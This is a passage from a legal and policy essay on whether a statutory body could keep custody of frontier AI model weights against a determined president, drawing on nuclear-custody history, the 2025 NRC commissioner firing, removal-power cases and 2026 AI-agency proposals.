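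The word "custody" also came to mean less as American nuclear weapons spread to allied forces in Europe, because the law required the weapons to stay in American hands. The Defense Department considered this requirement met if nobody could get a weapon without permission except by "an act of force". On slower systems, an American soldier kept the core or the arming plug until the order to fire, but some aircraft and missiles on alert had to react too quickly for that. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that an American guard beside a loaded allied aircraft might amount to custody, but he thought custody ended once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading the weapon already went too far, and he proposed changing the law. A statute for AI custody could avoid some of these disputes by stating which physical acts, such as loading a model's weights onto another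 agency's chips, count as giving up custody.

### What civilian custody delayed

The armed forces began asking for the bombs in December 1946 and received their first nuclear cores more than four years later. During that time they could not launch a nuclear attack without first obtaining weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special, and that a more casual attitude in the early years could have been disastrous, especially in responding to Soviet and Chinese actions. It is hard to know how much of this caution came from the AEC, since Truman could have ended the arrangement at any time.

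Civilian custody did not limit the number of weapons. The AEC kept building them even when Lilienthal doubted that the military needed so many, and the total grew from 13 to more than 12,000 in 12 years. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin said the Army required 151,000.

Wellerstein gives three connected reasons why the AEC lost custody. The Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Korean War made speed seem more important. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, because they either trusted the military more or thought the issue mattered less. And designers replaced removable cores with sealed weapons, which left no separate part for a civilian to keep. The Defense Department's history puts more weight on speed and technology. By the 1960s, warheads sat ready on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time to decide had shrunk from hours to minutes.

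Technology probably played a smaller part in ending civilian custody than the official history suggests. Wellerstein points out that engineers could have designed weapons to suit civilian custody if presidents had insisted on it. Instead, the weapons were designed for readiness, which made separate custody impractical, and this became a reason to end it.

Frontier AI could follow the same course. A model waiting for release is like a bomb whose core is kept in a vault. If the military came to rely on a model to repel cyberattacks within seconds, it would want the model running on its own machines at all times. A custody body would then have to choose, as the AEC did in 1955, between placing its own staff inside military sites and trusting the officers there. It could ask for hardware that keeps the weights under its control at those sites, but it would have to ask before the military chose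 its systems.

The commission's legal weakness was that Section 6 entitled presidents to order it to hand over the weapons, so they did not have to fire commissioners to get them. The official history describes many objections and delays by the AEC but no refusal of a presidential order. A custody statute with a similar clause would have the same result, however well it protected members from removal.

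### Why Congress split the commission in 1974

The AEC also promoted civilian nuclear power while regulating its safety, and by the early 1970s critics argued that it could not do both well. An agency that wanted more reactors had a reason to approve doubtful ones. In 1974 Congress dissolved the AEC and divided its functions between regulatory and research bodies, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* notes. Weapons production and research went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC opened in 1975 with only the licensing and related regulatory work.

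Congress gave the NRC the same five seats and staggered five-year terms as the older commission, with the usual limit of three seats for any one party. Its removal clause, as reproduced on LegalFix, matches the 1946 clause word for word. As on most commissions, the clause does not protect the chairmanship. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers*, the chairman serves in that role at "the pleasure of the President".

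Unlike most regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resembles a custodian, because a company needs its permission before building or running a commercial reactor. If the commission does nothing, the reactor stays unbuilt. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) mentions a company whose reactor design the NRC rejected because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. An executive of that company later stood beside President Donald Trump as he signed orders to change how the NRC works.

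### The firing of Christopher Hanson

Trump signed those orders on 23 May 2025, a day after the Supreme Court let his dismissal of a labor board member stand. On 13 June, a White House personnel official emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, to say that his position was "terminated effective immediately", without giving a reason. A White House spokesperson told NPR that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

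Hanson had support from both parties. Trump himself appointed him in 2020, President Joe Biden made him chairman in 2021, and the Senate confirmed him again in 2024 by a large bipartisan majority, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*. His term was due to run until 2029. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson called the dismissal illegal, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) notes that he did not challenge it. A lasting reinstatement was already unlikely by then.

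Hanson's firing changed which party controlled the commission. The NRC had three Democrats and two Republicans before the firing. One term ends each June, and Republicans held the seats whose terms ended in 2025 and 2026, so the first Democratic seat would not have opened until June 2027. Instead, Ho Nieh, a Republican, was sworn in to Hanson's former seat on 4 December 2025, for the term ending in 2029. A second Republican, Douglas Weaver, filled another vacancy on 22 December, giving Republicans a 3–2 majority about 18 months sooner than expiring terms would have.

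In the summer of 2025, one Republican commissioner's term ended before the Senate had reconfirmed him, and another Republican resigned. Morgan Lewis maintains that the NRC kept its quorum of three throughout, while Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that only the two Democrats remained at one point. On either account, a single dismissal had left a full commission so close to losing its quorum that ordinary departures could have stopped its work.

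Democratic senators did not respond by blocking Trump's nominees. The Senate confirmed Nieh 66 to 32, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Nears Full Strength with Nieh Confirmation* (2025), and Weaver 71 to 29. Both men had relevant experience, and Weaver had worked at the NRC for nearly 20 years. The president could therefore gain a majority without appointing unqualified loyalists, and the senators who approved his choices may have thought experienced commissioners were the best they could get.

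Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026, replacing David Wright, another Republican. Nuclear News' *The NRC is back to five commissioners* (2026) reported that the two Democrats, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, were still on the commission that month. In June Weaver began a new term that runs until 2031. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, the NRC still had members of both parties, but after Trump v. Slaughter its two Democrats had little reason to think their removal clause would protect them.

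### An executive order rewrites the rules

Executive Order 14300 was the most important of the May 2025 orders for the NRC. It faulted the commission for approving too few reactors and called for a "wholesale revision" of its safety rules, to be carried out with the White House's regulatory review office and the Department of Government Efficiency. It also called for staff cuts and reconsideration of some radiation limits. The NRC also cites Trump's February 2025 order on White House review in a rule it completed in October 2026. White House officials could therefore influence a safety rule while the commission was still writing it.

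The NRC carried out much of this program in 2026:

- In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought this might be its most consequential licensing change in a generation.
- On 22 October it announced a final rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorized. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their own reactor differs from the one tested.
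- On 30 October it announced a faster schedule for hearings in which opponents contest a license. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that most cases should now take about a year, and that hearings will start before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review.
- On 12 November it narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers to new designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

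Nieh presented these changes as carrying out a presidential order. In Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), he says the October rule on test data "delivers the EO 14300 vision". A commission can adopt a president's program because its members agree with it, and Nieh has also emphasized his commitment to the NRC's independence. But his statement about the rule gives little sign that Congress set up the agency to be independent of the White House.

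The orders also weakened the NRC's power to refuse by creating a way around it. The energy secretary, who serves at will, can now approve some advanced reactor designs and projects, according to a news report reposted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. A custody body would have a similar problem if a developer kept a copy of the model's weights, because a president who could not persuade the body would ask the developer instead.

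### Too slow or too compliant

The administration argues that the NRC had become an obstacle to a technology the country needs. The NRC had approved few commercial reactors in decades, and contested hearings often took years. Trump wanted to quadruple nuclear output within 25 years, and demand for electricity was growing. Congress shared part of the complaint and directed the NRC to work faster in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The October hearing rule implements both that law and the president's order. The NRC also points out that the new hearing schedule does not change the licensing standards.

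Critics reply that a safety regulator must be free to make decisions the industry dislikes. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental watchdog group, told NPR that the NRC must judge safety "without regard for the financial health of the nuclear industry", and he saw Hanson's firing as one of several attacks on that freedom. Representative Frank Pallone, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025), argued that Congress had insulated the commission from presidents to protect public health. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse made a more commercial argument. He voted for Weaver but warned in Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025) that the industry's success "depends upon the credibility of its regulator". People who live near a reactor are less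 likely to trust a regulator's judgment that it is safe if the regulator seems to be following orders.

The complaint about delay is well founded, but it does little to justify firing Hanson. Congress had already passed a law to speed up the NRC, and the White House did not name any reactor or rule that Hanson had held up. The White House said it wanted agreement among leaders, but a party limit and a removal clause are meant to protect disagreement.

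It is much harder to judge whether the changes have made reactors less safe. American reactors have had a strong safety record since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and serious accidents are so rare that even much worse safety reviews might not lead to one for decades. Staff departures may be an earlier warning sign, and Bloomberg Government reported in November 2025 that many employees had left. A custody body would be just as hard to evaluate from outside, because years without known misuse could mean either that its members had refused improper requests or that nobody had discovered the ones they granted.

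No public evidence shows that Trump has ordered the NRC to license a particular reactor, so its willingness to refuse such an order is untested. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission resisted him in his first term when he wanted it to favor coal. In Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman recalls that resistance and says she strongly doubts it would happen again. Her colleague Ari Peskoe is more cautious, because a fired member could still go to court over the energy commission's own removal clause.

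## Legal forms still open to an AI custody body

Members of a custody body built like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have little protection from removal after *Slaughter*, because that commission writes binding rules and penalizes companies. Congress could instead create a body with fewer powers, place one in another branch or outside the government, or let the president fire the members but make firing them less useful. The form matters most in the first weeks after a president decides to override the body, since nobody can take back a copied model.

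### A body that only stores and refuses

In the simplest design, developers would deposit encrypted weights under a contract, and a board would keep them until enough members voted for release. The board would not write rules for companies, impose fines or file lawsuits, so it would lack the three powers that made the FTC executive. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can create offices with no "sovereign power". Chief Justice John Roberts also cited a 1989 opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia saw no strict constitutional obstacle to a "branchless" agency, as long as it exercised no governmental power.

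Refusing to hand over an AI system is harder to classify than storing it. A board that won't give a company's property to a stranger is acting as any warehouse would. But when the Pentagon asks for the system, the board is deciding on the public's behalf whether the armed forces may have a powerful tool, and a judge could easily classify that as governing.

Lacking the FTC's three powers may not be enough to let an AI custody body keep removal protections. Frank Myers, the postmaster in the 1926 removal case, wrote no rules for industry and brought no lawsuits. He ran an office that held and delivered other people's property, which is fairly close to custody. Rebecca Slaughter's own lawyers agreed that a postmaster's work was purely executive.

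A more recent case is worse for an AI custody body. Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit that trained people, gave grants and brought warring parties together. Although the institute had no power over American companies, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit found in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) that it probably exercised substantial executive power, because brokering peace abroad is part of the president's control of foreign affairs. The panel counted even the institute's fellowships as "soft-power initiatives". The order was short and preliminary, but its reasoning would cover a board that decided whether the military could use a frontier model.

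Bodies that only give advice have a better chance of keeping removal protections. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested in December 2025 that Humphrey's Executor might protect only "purely advisory" agencies such as the Commission on Civil Rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*. Even advisory bodies may not be safe. Trump fired two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs and reports on them. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, expects their lawsuit to affect other agencies. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reports that an appeals panel considered the removal of members of two little-known boards on 17 November 2026. If courts won't protect advisers, they are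 unlikely to protect a board whose refusal has practical force.

The custody body's removal protections are probably safest if it holds only privately owned models that developers deposit voluntarily. Even then, its members would learn whether they were protected only after the president fired one of them and a court ruled on the firing. The 2025 cases suggest that the fired member would already be out of office when the court ruled.

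### A founding-era counterpart for AI

The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection because of the precedent set by the early national banks, and the Congressional Research Service thinks courts might look for a similar precedent before protecting any other agency. Supporters of an AI body could argue that frontier models resemble the money supply because a government may be tempted to use either for a quick gain that harms the public later. Alexander Hamilton wanted the First Bank to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and a president who wanted to use a model before an election would face much the same temptation.

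That argument probably fails, because the Supreme Court tied the exception in *Cook* to a principle about monetary policy. The early institution most like an AI vault was the arsenal, and its history favors presidential control. In 1794 Congress authorized federal arsenals and put an officer under the War Department in charge of keeping and distributing military stores. The Mint Board, which checked the quality of new coins, may be a better precedent for independence because the chief justice sat on it, but most of its members were Cabinet secretaries, and Roberts thought a president could have removed even the chief justice from the board.

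Part-private ownership would copy another feature of the early banks. Robert Morris, who managed the government's finances in 1781, expected the Bank of North America to support American credit "by the ties of private interest". Its shareholders would lose money if politicians ruined the currency, so their interest roughly matched the bank's public purpose. Developers are the obvious shareholders in an AI custody body, but they would often gain from a model's release. Insurers might be better owners if they had to pay for damage that a released model caused. A court would still consider what the body did, and private shareholders would not make its work any more like central banking.

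A president could dismiss the members of such a body in a day and leave them to sue. *Cook* confirms that judges can keep an official in office during a lawsuit, but only if the official meets the usual conditions for a preliminary injunction, including a good chance of winning. Members whose claim depended on a doubtful comparison with an eighteenth-century bank would probably lose their seats before trial.

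### Custody inside Congress

Congress could put the custody body in the legislative branch, alongside the Library of Congress or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, as long as it does not "foist" them on the president.

The best recent test involved Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office inside the Library of Congress and advises lawmakers. On 9 May 2025 she published a report concluding that AI developers would probably need licenses for some uses of copyrighted works in training. The White House fired her by email the next day. Trump had fired her superior, the librarian of Congress, on 8 May, and then named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche acting librarian.

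In *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to stop officials from interfering with Perlmutter's work as register of copyrights. The majority reasoned that only the Librarian of Congress can fire the register, and that the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president name acting heads of executive agencies, probably does not cover the Library. The Supreme Court left the order in place on 30 June 2026 but did not decide whether a president can remove Library officials, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

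The order came four months after the email, which would be far too late for a custodian who had lost access to the vault. But Perlmutter seems to have kept working in the meantime because, as far as she knew, nobody at the Library had recognized Blanche as its head. Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve partly for a similar reason. A custody body's staff may decide what happens in the weeks before a judge can act, so its statute should specify whose orders they follow while a removal is in dispute.

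The Library's weak point is that the president appoints the librarian. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, the government argued in its request to the Court that a president can fire the librarian and that a new one can then fire the register. It also argued that judges could award Perlmutter only back pay. SCOTUSblog also reports that the dissenting appeals judge, Justin Walker, considered the Library part of the executive branch.

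Congressional leaders could appoint the custodians themselves, but older precedents limit the powers those custodians could hold. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against the original Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members. The Court held that such appointees may investigate and report to Congress but may not enforce the law. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) applied a related rule to the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office. Because Congress can remove the comptroller general, it could not let that official decide which budget cuts the president had to make.

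A 1991 Supreme Court case is an even closer parallel to custody. Congress had leased Washington's airports to a regional authority on the condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The Court struck down the board. It held that agents of Congress could not hold the veto if it was an executive power, and that Congress had to pass a law each time if it was a legislative one. A vote by congressional appointees to refuse the president a model looks much like that veto. Supporters may not be able to defend the arrangement by pointing out that developers agreed to it, because Virginia and the District of Columbia had also agreed to the airport board.

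Congress could, with little legal risk, keep a copy of a model for its own study or hold one share of a key so that it can observe what others do. If Congress held the deciding vote, a court might well strike that vote down. Congressional leaders could also replace their appointees within days, which is a serious weakness when one party controls the White House and both houses.

### Approval by judges

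Federal judges have the job security that commissioners lost, because the Constitution lets them serve for life unless they are removed by impeachment. Congress could require a custodian to get a judge's order before releasing a model, much as police generally need a warrant before a search. A suitable court for secret work already exists. Since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, now made up of 11 federal judges chosen by the chief justice, has ruled on government requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government.

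The statute would have to give judges a legal question to answer. In 1792 several federal judges refused to review veterans' pension claims under a law that let the secretary of war revise their decisions, because they did not consider the task judicial. A judge could decide whether the military had shown that it needed a model to stop an attack in progress. Whether it would be wise to give the model to the National Security Agency is a policy choice, and the Supreme Court would probably not allow Congress to assign it to judges.

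A specialized court could include more technical experts, but its members' jobs would be less secure, because *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect such judges from removal. Only a majority of the judges on a federal appeals court can remove judges of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. An AI court might copy this unusual safeguard. However, Roberts justified protecting judges in the District of Columbia on the ground that they exercise judicial power, and a court that only approved releases would have trouble showing that it exercised such power.

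Congress could also let judges appoint the custodians, as they once appointed independent counsels. The president would then not choose the custodians, but might still be able to dismiss them. After *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether a president can directly remove a lower-ranking officer whom a court appointed.

Judicial approval has one large advantage over every kind of removal protection, because the judge acts before the weights are released. An official who is fired and sues may win only after the weights are on someone else's computers. But the government could bypass the court. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the surveillance court's approval, and the public found out only in December 2005. The agency could do this because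 it already controlled the equipment. A court order would therefore need to be technically as well as legally necessary for release, for example by giving the court a share of the key to the weights.

The surveillance law also lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps and apply to the court up to seven days later. A similar exception would defeat the purpose of a custody statute, since a week is more than enough time to copy a model. A judge on call around the clock would handle emergencies better. Ending the arrangement openly would require an act of Congress, which usually takes months.

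### A private or nonprofit custodian

Developers could also deposit their models with a private corporation, which might have a federal charter or be an ordinary nonprofit under state law. A president has no power to fire a private corporation's directors, but it is difficult to keep the corporation private while it does a public job.

Calling the custodian a nonprofit would do little to free it from the constitutional limits on government. Congress set up the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* as a nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not a government agency, yet both sides in the case accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. Congress also declared that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was not a government agency. After Amtrak refused to display an artist's political billboard at Penn Station in New York, the Supreme Court held in 1995 that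 the First Amendment applied to Amtrak as it does to any other part of the government. In 2015 the Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, in a dispute over its role in writing performance standards that affected freight railroads.

The D.C. Circuit applied the resulting test to the Institute of Peace. A corporation is part of the government if the government

1. creates it by special law,
2. does so to further governmental objectives, and
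3. keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A custodian could stay private by failing the third condition. For example, the president might appoint two of its seven directors, while universities, insurers and state governments chose the other five. Temporary government control may not meet the condition either. In 2017 the same appeals court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae had remained private during a federal conservatorship.

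A private custodian would have to give up public power in exchange. The Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that Congress could not let coal producers set binding rules for their competitors, and an appeals court struck down Amtrak's part in the performance standards in 2016 for a similar reason. So the custodian could not force a developer to deposit anything and would depend on contracts. A developer under pressure from the White House might ask for its model back, so the contract would have to make the deposit irrevocable for a fixed period.

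The takeover of the Institute of Peace also shows how quickly a president can seize an organization that has its own building and board. Three of its 15 board seats belonged to the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the president of the National Defense University. Trump fired the appointed members on 14 March 2025. The three who remained replaced the institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another federal agency. Roll Call's *Judge reverses Trump administration takeover of Institute of Peace* (2025) reports that a former contractor broke into the building during the takeover, and The Spectator's *The future of the Trump-rebranded institutions lies in court* describes federal police occupying it.

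Judge Beryl Howell declined to issue an emergency order that first week. She ruled the takeover unlawful on 19 May, 66 days after the firings. The institute's acting president, George Moose, then returned to the building with private security guards, as PBS's *Institute of Peace reclaims its headquarters after court win over DOGE* reported. The appeals court suspended her ruling on 27 June, after it had been in force for 39 days. If the institute had held an AI model, someone with access to the building could have copied it in an afternoon, long before the May ruling.

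A truly private custodian would have a stronger case in court than the institute did. Judges sided with the government in the institute's case because they thought being unable to control executive power harms a president more than losing a post harms a fired official. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company defending its property against officials acting without statutory authority. The custodian should still keep cabinet officers off its board and have no rule that lets a few remaining directors act alone.

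### Members without tenure, bound by voting rules

Congress could let the president fire custodians at will but limit what the remaining ones can do by requiring fixed quorums and supermajority votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests both rules and points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies.

Suppose a custody body has seven seats, allows no more than four members from one party, and needs five members for a quorum and five votes for a release. The president's party holds four seats. If the president fires the other three members, the remaining four are one too few to act, so the president needs the Senate to confirm a fifth member from outside the party. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, replacing Christopher Hanson took just under six months with a friendly Senate. For-cause protection delayed the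 final loss of Slaughter's seat by about as long, but the custody body would get this delay without having to win in court. Voting rules are still only a partial substitute for tenure, because they do not stop a president from threatening to fire a member who votes no.

A court might also accept the challenge to fixed quorums that Kelliher describes in the Yale Journal on Regulation. In his view, the requirement would then revert to a majority of the members in office, so a loyal member who was the only one left could release a model alone. A custody body would have a stronger defense than most agencies because its statute would order the model to stay locked unless five members agreed otherwise. Even an empty board would be carrying out the law, whereas the labor board could no longer apply the law to the disputes before it when it lost its quorum. The statute should also provide that the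 power to release lapses if a court strikes down the quorum.

Congress could require notice and a waiting period before a release. Major arms sales already require notice to Congress and a wait of up to 30 days. But the president can waive the wait in an emergency, as Trump did in 2019 for about $8 billion of weapons for Saudi Arabia and other countries. Congress passed resolutions against some of those sales, and he vetoed them. Notice requirements for firings have worked even less well. Presidents must tell Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump ignored this requirement when he fired more than a dozen in January 2025. A judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and fire them again a month later. A waiting period would help a custody body only if the key could not work until the period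 ended.

Another procedural rule has survived in court since *Slaughter*. The director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, reports to the head of a larger media agency, who can remove the director only with a separate advisory board's approval (Yale Journal on Regulation, *D.C. Circuit Review*). A bipartisan group in Congress strengthened these safeguards in 2020 to keep politics out of the networks (Michigan Public, 2025). In 2025, Trump fired six of the board's seven members, and the agency put the director, Michael Abramowitz, on leave along with about 1,300 employees. On 10 November 2026, an appeals court unanimously held that the agency could not fire Abramowitz without the board's approval (Hoyt, 2026, *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*).

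Emptying the board therefore left nobody who could lawfully approve the firing. A custody body could use the same rule to protect its head of security. But the Supreme Court might still decide that a president can fire such an official directly, and Abramowitz's win in court did not restore the time he lost on leave. In a related case in March 2026, a judge voided four months of decisions by Kari Lake, who had run the media agency without a valid appointment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge voids Voice of America layoffs*. A ruling like that can reverse layoffs months later, but it could not undo the copying of a model.

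### A president's promise to respect tenure

The easiest substitute for legal removal protection is a promise from the president. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, thinks Congress probably can't make an AI commission independent, and suggests that the president might publicly agree to remove its members only for cause. He acknowledges that nobody could enforce the agreement but thinks it could still be important. Dismissing a member without cause would at least look like breaking a promise, though Trump's presidency gives little reason to expect that to be enough to prevent it.

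The Watergate scandal produced a stronger version. In May 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate President Richard Nixon's administration. Richardson issued a regulation promising not to interfere with Cox's decisions or remove him except for "extraordinary improprieties". When Cox insisted on getting Nixon's secret recordings that October, Nixon ordered Richardson to fire him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. Solicitor General Robert Bork, who was third in line, carried out the order the same evening.

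Bork did not revoke the regulation until three days later. In November a federal judge ruled that the firing was illegal because the regulation had still been in force, but Cox had not asked for his job back. Public anger had more effect than the ruling. Within two weeks of the firing, Nixon's administration had appointed a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, under a regulation that also required the president to consult congressional leaders of both parties and find a consensus among them before removing him. Jaworski went to court for the recordings, and in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) the Supreme Court ruled that the regulation had the force of law for as long as it existed. Nixon handed over the recordings and resigned in August.

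A regulation therefore offers more protection than Sunstein's pledge, because a court can enforce it until someone revokes it. To revoke one that protected custodians, a president would need only one official willing to do it, and perhaps an afternoon. That delay might be just long enough for an official to refuse and for the public to notice. Jaworski probably kept his job because Nixon was already politically weak, so his case is little evidence of how a regulation would hold up against a popular president who claims that a model is needed for national defense.

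Neither kind of promise would bind later presidents. The Court wrote in *Free Enterprise Fund* that presidents can restrain themselves but cannot reduce their successors' powers. A developer that deposits a model for ten years would be relying on at least one later president who had not made the promise.

### Military and emergency powers

A president who cannot persuade a custody body might instead seize the machines that run the AI. Besides the Defense Production Act, the president could use the Communications Act of 1934, which allows a president who proclaims a threat of war to take over or close facilities for wire communication. It is uncertain whether a modern data center counts as such a facility. Congress can pass a resolution to end a declared national emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the border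 with Mexico.

The main precedent against seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which Roberts cited in *Slaughter* as proof that a president "is not all powerful". During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case. The Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to take them. Although it acted unusually fast, the seizure had by then lasted 55 days. The owners got their mills back in working order, but a government that had to return a seized model could have kept a copy.

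Congress could strengthen the custodian's legal position by stating that no emergency law applies to deposited models. Justice Robert Jackson explained in *Youngstown* that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress. But Congress cannot take away powers the Constitution itself gives the president, and even the dissenters in *Slaughter* accepted this for war and foreign affairs. A request to use a model to stop a cyberattack already under way would be the hardest to refuse, legally and otherwise. The statute should probably provide for that case openly, allowing limited use on the custodian's own computers but barring any transfer of the weights.

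A president could also sideline custodians less visibly, by revoking their security clearances. The president controls access to classified information, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court largely kept other bodies from second-guessing clearance decisions. A custodian who lost a clearance might keep the seat but be unable to enter the vault or read a request. Judges and members of Congress don't need clearances because their offices give them access, which is an advantage of placing part of the key with them.

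Splitting the key among people in different cities would help under any legal form Congress chose. Federal agents who seized one building would get only one share, and the other keyholders could go to a judge before agents reached them. Splitting the key would not help with a model in daily use at a military site, because the armed forces already have the machines.

### The seven forms compared

The times below assume a president who acts openly and whose party controls the Senate.

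| Form | Main legal weakness | Who could undo it, and how fast | Would a court act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body that only stores and refuses | Refusing the military may count as executive power | The president, in a day, if courts classify it as executive | Doubtful |
| Body modeled on the Federal Reserve | AI has no clear founding-era counterpart | The president, in a day | Unlikely |
| Body inside Congress | Congress's appointees may not execute the law | Congressional leaders, in days | Perhaps, if staff ignore an unlawful replacement; Perlmutter waited four months |
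| Approval by judges | Judges can decide legal questions but not policy | Congress and the president by statute, in months | Yes, if the key cannot work without the order |
| Private custodian | It cannot compel deposits, and becomes governmental if the president appoints most directors | The developer, if the contract allows; the president by seizure, in hours | Better odds than most, but the steel case took 55 days |
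| At-will members with a fixed quorum and supermajority | A president could challenge the quorum or threaten members | The president and Senate, in about six months | The delay does not depend on a court unless someone challenges the quorum |
| Presidential pledge or regulation | No one can enforce a pledge, and officials can revoke a regulation | The president, in a day | No for a pledge; a regulation binds only until revoked |

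## Whether a commission could refuse a determined president

Most of the AI bodies that lawmakers and scholars proposed in 2026 would have no models to withhold from a president. They would license, inspect or fine developers, but the models would stay on the developers' computers. A president who wanted to use one would put pressure on the company and could ignore the commission.

### Regulators and custodians among the 2026 proposals

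Sunstein suggests a five-member AI Regulatory Commission that could write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should also license models. The commission could order a developer to keep a model off the market, but it would not have a copy of the model.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agency with closer oversight of the labs. In a post on 10 September, Khanna (2026) compared it to the agencies that regulate nuclear power and airplanes. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would require licenses for both training and deploying frontier models. Independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to the agency but would not control the model weights. Employees who disabled a kill switch or containment system would face criminal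 penalties.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) also starts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It proposes an agency with its own funding and firm deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, rules Congress had already written would take effect automatically. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the law. These lawsuits would help against a hostile White House, because a president cannot fire a state attorney general, but the agency would still be a regulator.

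Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, argues that AI needs a non-partisan expert federal agency, but that *Slaughter* has made one "functionally impossible". He does not expect the Federal Reserve's exception to help. He thinks companies can plan around rules they dislike, but not if the rules change with every president.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that every federal agency except the Fed now answers to the White House. This slightly overstates the ruling, which left several kinds of body undecided. He proposes instead a private board that would write safety standards but not have custody of models, and a corps of auditors who would check whether labs meet the standards. He takes the idea from international accounting. In 2001 the accounting standards board separated from the industry that paid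 for it, and its members left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but no other power over it.

The main bills in Congress rely on departments instead of commissions:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) announced in July, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to slow or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm.
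- The FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced the same day according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), relies on private organizations to assess developers. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the Commerce Department would license those organizations and could step in only against an imminent catastrophic risk.
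- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports.

The only bipartisan commission among these proposals would be purely advisory. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes that Congress create it and give it six months to produce a first report.

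Only designs for a centralized AI project address custody. In one, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an expert board that would have to approve, by a supermajority, each major step in a model's development, including its first use inside the project. But she would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses to policymakers. The board would therefore have no say if a president used an approved model against a political opponent.

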